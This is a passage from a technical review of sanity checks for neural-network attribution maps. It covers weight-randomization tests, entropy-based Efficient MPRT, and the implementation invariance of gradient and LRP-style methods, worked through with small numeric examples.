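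The direction of this change supports Binder and colleagues, but about nine tenths of the largest gap remained. The earlier imaginary method draws the same edges whatever the weights and adds noise with nine times their variance, so the correlation between two of its maps is only 0.1. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise would cut the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 times that of the edges and raise the correlation, and with it the SSIM, to about 0.85. If the gradient methods scored well mainly because of noise of this kind, the gap should have shrunk much more. However, the noise in real gradients is not fully independent from one copy to the next, so some of it may remain after averaging.

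Smooth MPRT also changes the method being tested. Averaging the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input gives SmoothGrad, so the result describes SmoothGrad's map and not the noisy map that a user of the plain gradient would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the method and that removing it may give unrepresentative results.

### Starting the cascade at the pixels

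These measurements used a cascade from the first layer up, as Binder and colleagues had recommended. To isolate the effect of the order, Hedström and colleagues ran the ordinary test in both directions. Accuracy fell to chance in both as soon as one layer was randomized. From the bottom up, the maps changed faster and the gaps between methods were smaller. Maps from guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, which had barely changed from the top down, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

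The earlier theory predicts this response because both methods depend on the early layers. If the first-layer weights of the two-pixel network change from (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (0, 1) and (1, 0), the guided map changes from (4, 2) to (0, 2). The cosine similarity between these maps is 0.45, whereas changing only the output weights cannot lower it below 0.8.

A bottom-up cascade therefore cannot replace a top-down one. A method can do well on the bottom-up test while ignoring everything above the first few layers, even though those upper layers turn the network's features into a decision.

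Hedström and colleagues defend randomizing layers from the bottom up because it disrupts the forward pass more. They used LRP-ε to explain a middle layer and the output layer, then randomized either the first layer or the last. Randomizing the first layer changed both explanations, while randomizing the last changed only the output explanation, and by less. The middle layer's explanation could not have changed when the last layer was randomized, because a middle layer does not depend on the layers above it.

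### Complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It sorts the scores of each map into $B$ bins of equal width and calculates the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin. The complexity of the map is the entropy of these shares:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all of them. The result of the test is the relative rise in complexity from the trained network's map $e$ to the random network's map $\hat e$:

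$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

Suppose a map has 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another. Its entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If randomization spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They expect a positive $q$ from a faithful method, because a random network has learned nothing and its map should contain less information.

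The test avoids SSIM's bias toward noise. Random scores have about the same entropy before and after randomization, so their $q$ is close to zero. Purely random maps scored consistently lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, GradCAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than the random maps.

Ten attribution methods were tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every case, and the ranking differed considerably from the original test's. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

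This reversal is weak evidence that guided backpropagation depends more on the weights, because the entropy of a histogram does not depend on where the scores are. Swapping the output weights of the two-pixel network changes the gradient map from (3, 0) to (0, 3). All the attribution moves to the other pixel, but both maps contain one 3 and one 0, so the entropy stays the same and $q$ is zero. Attribution could likewise move from the dog to the lawn without changing the map's complexity.

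Dividing by $\xi(e)$ also puts noisy methods at a disadvantage. With 100 bins, entropy cannot exceed 4.61, so a map whose entropy starts at 2 can rise by up to 130%, while one that starts at 3 can rise by only 54%. A method whose trained map already has widely spread scores therefore has a smaller maximum increase, however strongly it responds to the weights.

Guided backpropagation could even score higher because it tends to copy the image. According to Nie and colleagues, it reproduces only part of the image in a trained network and most of it in a random one. A partial copy leaves many pixels near zero, while a fuller copy has scores that vary widely, so randomizing the network would raise the entropy. This increase would be a real response to the weights of the early layers, but it would not make the trained map a better explanation of the decision.

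### Are the new tests more reliable?

Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by perturbing the inputs or the weights, either slightly or severely. After a slight perturbation, a reliable test should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. After a severe one, the scores should differ and the rankings should fall. The reliability score averages how well a test meets these four requirements, with 1 being a perfect score. The table gives its average over four groups of attribution methods.

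| Network and data | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Each variant beat the original in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but Efficient MPRT gained most of its advantage on the small networks. The three tests are nearly equal on photographs. The score measures consistency, not correctness, so a test that is insensitive to where the attribution scores lie could still do well.

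Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested respond to the weights to some degree and pass a yes-or-no version of the test. This is consistent with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that most modified backpropagation methods ignore the later layers, because a fully random network also has random early layers, which those methods do depend on.

Other researchers have adopted Efficient MPRT partly because it takes less computation than the original. *REPEAT* (2024) chose it for that reason and applied it to estimates of how uncertain an attribution is. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combined it with the SSIM between maps for two different classes. This combination makes sense because SSIM detects changes in position that the entropy does not.

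### A vision transformer and a split network

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) returns to comparing maps directly. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the pixel ranking changed least for the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The outlines in its maps also persisted, with a correlation of 0.469 between histograms of oriented gradients, compared with 0.457 for LRP-ε on VGG-16. The input factor could contribute to both results, because the αβ rule, like LRP-ε, divides relevance at the first layer in proportion to each pixel's value times its weight.

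The paper also reports three measurements of the methods on the trained transformer. The table gives the largest change in a map when the image changes slightly (stability), the output that remains as the highest-scored fifth of the image is removed step by step (removal), and the share of the attribution that lies on the object (localization). The removal and localization results come from 565 ImageNet photographs, and the stability results from 200 of them.

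| Method | Change under small input noise (lower is more stable) | Remaining output (lower is better) | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.290 | 8.08 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.597 | 7.02 | 0.517 |
| LRP-γ | 0.300 | 6.64 | 0.644 |
| αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.166 | 6.97 | 0.509 |

The plain gradient does worst in every column. The αβ rule's ranking changes least when the weights are randomized, and the rule is also the most stable under input noise. Stability under noise is not clearly a merit, because a method that copied the image would also be stable when the image hardly changed. On the removal test, the αβ rule is level with SmoothGrad.

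*Hidden Monotonicity* provides a similar case with SplitLRP, whose relevance barely changed when the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were random. The method starts by splitting the network into two networks $g$ and $h$ that have no negative weights and whose difference $g - h$ equals the original output. In the two-pixel network with output weights (2, −1), the positive weight goes to $g$ and the negative one to $h$:

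$$g = 2(2x_1 + x_2) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 , \qquad h = x_1 + 2x_2 .$$

The gradient of $g - h$ is (3, 0), the true gradient. The gradient of $g$ alone is (4, 2), which equals the guided backpropagation map. Swapping the output weights changes the gradient of $g$ to (2, 4).

Splitting the network preserves the cancellation between its two parts if the method later subtracts one from the other, but a map from only one part loses that cancellation. SplitLRP applies LRP to the split network, which has no negative weights or activations. LRP-0 and the z+ rule are the same in such a network, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described could explain why SplitLRP is insensitive to weight changes.

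A companion method, SplitGrad, can be set between these extremes. It subtracts an offset controlled by $\alpha$ (unrelated to the α of the αβ rule). At $\alpha = 0.5$ it returns a multiple of the ordinary gradient, and at $\alpha = 0$ it resembles the gradient of the split network. The published maps use 0.4. Running the randomization test at several values of $\alpha$ would show directly how much sensitivity the cancellation provides.

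SplitLRP had the most stable maps in the VGG-16 comparison. Small input noise changed them by at most 0.282, compared with 1.069 for Integrated Gradients. But SplitLRP did worse than a random map on all three tests that remove high-scoring regions, while guided backpropagation, applied at a well-chosen layer, beat the random map on all three. Methods that are insensitive to the later layers can therefore do either well or poorly when regions are removed.

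### What the path distance can and cannot detect

The Hellinger distance, which *Playing the Network Backward* uses to compare the backward paths of two networks, depends on how much their path probabilities overlap. At each unit, with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ of moving to unit $i$ in the layer below, the overlap is

$$\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i} .$$

These overlaps multiply along a path, so the distance for the whole network takes only one backward pass to compute. In a 16-layer network where every unit has an overlap of 0.9, the total overlap is $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.19, and the distance is $\sqrt{1-0.19}$, or 0.90. Modest changes in every layer can therefore bring the distance close to its maximum of 1.

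The distance also cannot shrink as the paths go down through the layers, because paths that pass through different units in an upper layer remain different whatever happens later. This is why the distance rises at the first randomized layer, even if the paths end at the same pixels and the maps look alike. Across images, the rank correlation between the distance and the similarity of the maps was at most 0.19 in magnitude.

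Two fully random networks have a distance below 1 because some of their paths stop early at inactive units, and these short paths are more likely to coincide. When the calculation includes only paths that reach the input, the distance is practically 1.

A change in the weights can also leave the distance at zero. In the gradient version, the walk moves to each next unit with probability proportional to the size of the weight, so multiplying all the weights into one unit by the same number does not change these probabilities. If the first hidden unit of the two-pixel network has the weights (20, 10) instead of (2, 1), every path keeps its probability, but the gradient changes from (3, 0) to (39, 18). The second pixel's score rises from zero to almost half of the first pixel's.

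The LRP version has a related limitation, because its path probabilities do not depend on α and β. Under the z+ rule, paths through negative contributions add nothing to the map, but they still count toward the distance. A large distance therefore does not show that the map contains the information a user needs.

The distance can be used to map where two networks' backward paths differ. Its square is exactly the sum of non-negative shares, one for each place where a path can end, and the shares for the pixels form the map. This map compares the two networks but does not correct either network's attribution map.

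### When similarity measures disagree

Even for a single pair of maps, how much they appear to differ can depend on the measure. In the *qZACH-ViT* randomization checks, the transformer's own maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their highest-scored patches overlapped only about as much as expected by chance. The way the model constructs these maps may explain the discrepancy.

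The model divides an image into 196 patches and scores each patch on its evidence for the class. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model does this at two depths, and the final map is a weighted average of the two resulting maps. If the scores vary little from patch to patch, every weight is close to 1/196, and any two such maps, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

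For a single softmax, suppose that the evidence follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s_1$ in the trained network and $s_2$ in the random one, and that the two sets of numbers are unrelated. With many patches, the cosine between the maps is approximately

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right).$$

When both standard deviations are 0.2, the cosine is 0.96, even though the rank correlation is zero. When both are 1, the cosine is 0.37. So a cosine of 0.963 could come from two unrelated maps whose weights typically differ from their average by only about 20%.

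Cosine similarity and rank correlation can disagree even for maps with three patches. The maps (0.32, 0.33, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 but a rank correlation of −1. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine gives Pearson's correlation, which is −0.93 for these maps.

Cosine similarity is also higher than other measures for much smaller changes to the weights. When *qZACH-ViT* converted its trained networks to 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds the weights, the maps before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.999955 and an average rank correlation of 0.9944. The top tenth of patches overlapped by 96.9%. The maps hardly changed by any of these measures, but a pass mark of 0.98, for example, would accept them on cosine similarity and rank correlation and reject them on overlap.

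Neither cosine nor rank correlation is the better measure in every case. If all patches have nearly equal weights, their order depends on tiny differences, and the high cosine correctly shows that neither map gives any patch much more weight than the rest. But heatmaps are usually rescaled to the full range of colours, which makes those differences visible. For someone viewing the heatmap, the low overlap of the top patches is therefore more relevant.

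## Weight changes that leave the predictions the same

Randomizing a network's weights changes the function it computes, so the attribution map should change in a randomization test. Some other weight changes leave the function exactly the same, and a map that changes with them is in error. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical maps, a property they call implementation invariance.

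"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions, because attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, and this definition does not refer to the network's internals. There is also a practical reason to want this. If an architecture has more degrees of freedom than the function needs, several sets of weights give the same function, and training may settle on any of them depending on the initial weights. An attribution map that differed between them would partly reflect which set training happened to reach.

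The plain gradient has this property because a derivative depends only on the function. Backpropagation computes the derivative through the hidden layers, but by the chain rule the result is the same whichever layers those are. Integrated Gradients also has the property because it only averages gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as having it too.

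Implementation invariance is easy to satisfy on its own. A method that returned the input image for every network would satisfy it but would completely fail the randomization test.

### One sum, two sets of weights

A small network shows how a modified rule can break the property. It has two non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightnesses, and two hidden ReLU units without biases. With the first set of weights, the hidden units compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$, and the output equals the first. With the second set, they compute $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$, and the output equals the first minus the second. Both networks return $x_1+x_2$.

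At the input (1, 1), the methods give these maps:

| Method | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with zero baseline | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| z+ rule | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | (4, 4) | (4/3, 8/3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

In the second network, the z+ rule ignores the subtracted hidden unit and divides the relevance of 2 between the pixels in the ratio 2 to 1. LRP-0 includes that unit, so the hidden units' contributions of (2, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (1, 1).

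Here the modified methods respond more to the weight change than gradient-based methods do, although they should not respond at all because the function stays the same. The cosine between the z+ maps is 0.95 instead of 1. In the earlier two-pixel network, the z+ rule responded too little to the swap of output weights, giving a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0.

The distortion can be much larger. If the hidden units compute $(k+1)x_1+x_2$ and $kx_1$, their difference is still $x_1+x_2$, but the z+ rule gives the first pixel a share of $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which is 99% when $k=98$. The scores still add up to the logit, so this is an example of Sarpong and Commey's point that completeness does not imply implementation invariance.

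*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) makes a similar change to VGG-19. The test images are grids of pictures, and each classification head is connected to only one cell, so the other cells cannot affect that head's output. Adding a linear layer in front of the head left the function unchanged but moved nearly all the z+ attribution to the disconnected cells.

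The same can happen with only two pixels. Suppose a network computes its output, $x_1$, as $(x_1+9x_2)-9x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the z+ map is (0.1, 0.9), so 90% of the attribution goes to a pixel that doesn't affect the output. Because these weights were chosen deliberately, the example shows how badly the z+ rule can go wrong, but not how often training produces such weights.

### Where LRP-0 and DeepLIFT fail

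Sundararajan and colleagues count both LRP and DeepLIFT as violating implementation invariance, although LRP-0 and DeepLIFT passed in the example above. Their counterexample has a bias, which the network can apply in two places:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner sums differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks return zero. At (3, 1) both return 1. With a zero baseline where the method needs one, the scores are:

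| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

LRP-0 therefore breaks the property only if the rule leaves out the bias. The version that Ancona and colleagues analysed includes the bias and equals Gradient×Input in ReLU networks, so it is as invariant as the gradient.

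DeepLIFT has no such remedy. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of both pixels. In $g$, it cuts the first pixel's contribution by a third at that pixel's own ReLU and leaves the second pixel's contribution unchanged.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for differences in general. The rule does hold in a single chain of functions, because the intermediate differences cancel, but it fails when a unit receives several signals, as it does here.

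Order also matters when transformers multiply values they have computed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, an LRP variant that splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the relevances are (6, 6, 12), but if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). With either grouping, Gradient×Input gives 24 to each factor, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each.

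You et al. also trained small attention networks without a softmax on MNIST and found that the two groupings gave scores that were not fully correlated. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this regrouping, so the result only suggests a problem for standard transformers.

### The case for using the structure

Defenders of propagation methods consider the dependence on the network's structure deliberate. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents building that structure into the explanation as the purpose of these methods, and claims that this is how LRP avoids shattered gradients and sudden jumps in the map.

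The jumps are a real weakness of the gradient. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no jumps, but its Gradient×Input map changes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01) when the input changes from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01). Suppose that a network computes the maximum as

$$\tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The z+ map of this network changes only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), which seems a better account of two nearly equal pixels.

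It also matches the Shapley values, which average each pixel's contribution over every order of adding the pixels to an empty input. At (3, 2), the first pixel contributes 3 if added first and 1 if added second, so its Shapley value is 2. The second pixel contributes 2 if added first and 0 if added second, so its value is 1. The z+ map of this network is also (2, 1), but Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give (3, 0).

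But a network can also compute the same maximum as $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. The z+ map at (3, 2) is then (1, 2), which ranks the pixels in the opposite order. The defence therefore depends on whether trained networks tend to have the favourable kind of structure, which only experiments can show.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that raising γ in LRP-γ above zero, especially in the lower layers, gives more robust maps that come closer to the Shapley values in practice. This is a good reason to accept some dependence on the implementation, since exact Shapley values take far too much computation for images. The reason does not apply to LRP-0, which has the same jumps as Gradient×Input. SmoothGrad also gives smooth maps, without a modified backward rule. It gives about (0.5, 0.5) for the maximum of two nearly equal inputs and remains implementation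 invariant.

### The size of the weights

Besides their 2025 bound on singular values, Binder and colleagues derived one for the attribution scores themselves. They use the name LRP-β for the αβ rule with $\alpha = 1+\beta$. For a network with $n$ layers, they bound the distance between the highest and lowest possible scores by

$$1 \ \text{ if } \beta=0, \qquad 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} \ \text{ if } \beta>0 .$$

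The corresponding bound for the gradient is

$$2L^{n-1}\,\lVert W_n\rVert \cdots \lVert W_1\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the norm of a layer's weights and $L$ limits the slope of the activation function (1 for a ReLU).

The LRP-β bound contains no weights, but it assumes that the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1. The usual definition starts with the logit instead, so every score is multiplied by a number that depends on the weights.

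For LRP-γ, the bound holds only if γ is large enough that, at every unit with some positive contributions, the negative contributions add up to less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the positive ones in magnitude. According to the abstract, the constants for LRP-ε depend on the weight norms, but the paper does not derive a bound for that rule.

LRP-ε can give large scores when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, the output $x_1-0.99x_2$ is 0.01 at (1, 1). Starting from a relevance of 1 and with a negligible ε, LRP-ε gives the two inputs scores of 100 and −99, while the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the scores from either rule, which suggests that large weights are not the main problem for LRP-ε.

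The bound on the gradient can also rise when the gradient stays the same. In the second network for $x_1+x_2$, if we multiply the weights into the first hidden unit by ten and divide its output weight by ten, the function, the gradient and the z+ map stay the same, but the product of the two weight norms rises from about 3.4 to 22.5. A bound that depends on the weights therefore does not show that the map depends on them in the same way.

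Binder and colleagues altered the images and left the weights unchanged. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two sets of altered copies, averaged the maps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, with 50 noisy copies per set, the median distance for the squared gradient was 546 times that for LRP-β with β = 0, and 84.5 times that with β = 1. After they scaled each average to length 1, the ratios fell to 2.6 and 1.1. Most of the difference was therefore in the scale of the maps, which the usual randomization test removes before comparing them.

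The remaining advantage did not hold in every case. On a Swin transformer, the scaled distance for the squared gradient was 0.4 times that for LRP-γ with γ = 1,000. These distances measure stability when the inputs change, so they are at most indirect evidence about weight changes.

### When only the predictions stay the same

Implementation invariance guarantees that two networks get the same attributions only if the output being explained is the same in both for every input. Most methods explain a logit, while users see the probabilities that softmax computes from all the logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to each leaves every probability unchanged.

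Suppose a network has the logits $3x_1$ and 0, and new weights change them to $3x_1+5x_2$ and $5x_2$. The probabilities are the same for every input, but the gradient of the first logit changes from (3, 0) to (3, 5). Someone who regards the probabilities as the prediction will count this as a failure, because the gradient changed and the prediction didn't. Explaining a probability, or the difference between the two logits, avoids this problem.

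Retraining a network, pruning it (removing some of its weights) or quantizing it (rounding them) usually preserves the function only approximately. The property then guarantees nothing, because two functions can be close even when their gradients are not. The functions $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient of the first is always 1, while the gradient of the second varies between 0 and 2. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline changes by at most 0.01 here, because with a single input its score equals the change in output from the baseline. People can also exploit this gap by deliberately training a network to produce different maps while barely changing its predictions.

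A gradient map that changes after pruning may therefore be accurate, since the pruned network may respond differently to small changes in the pixels. A z+ map may change for the same reason, or only because the remaining weights compute a similar function in another way. Comparing the maps before and after pruning cannot distinguish these causes.

Engineers often merge batch normalization into a neighbouring layer, which changes that layer's weights but leaves the trained network's outputs the same. If an attribution map then changes by more than rounding error, the change comes from the attribution method, because the network still computes the same function. You et al. cite earlier work showing that LRP violates implementation invariance at batch normalization layers, and Binder et al. assume that these layers are already merged when they apply LRP.
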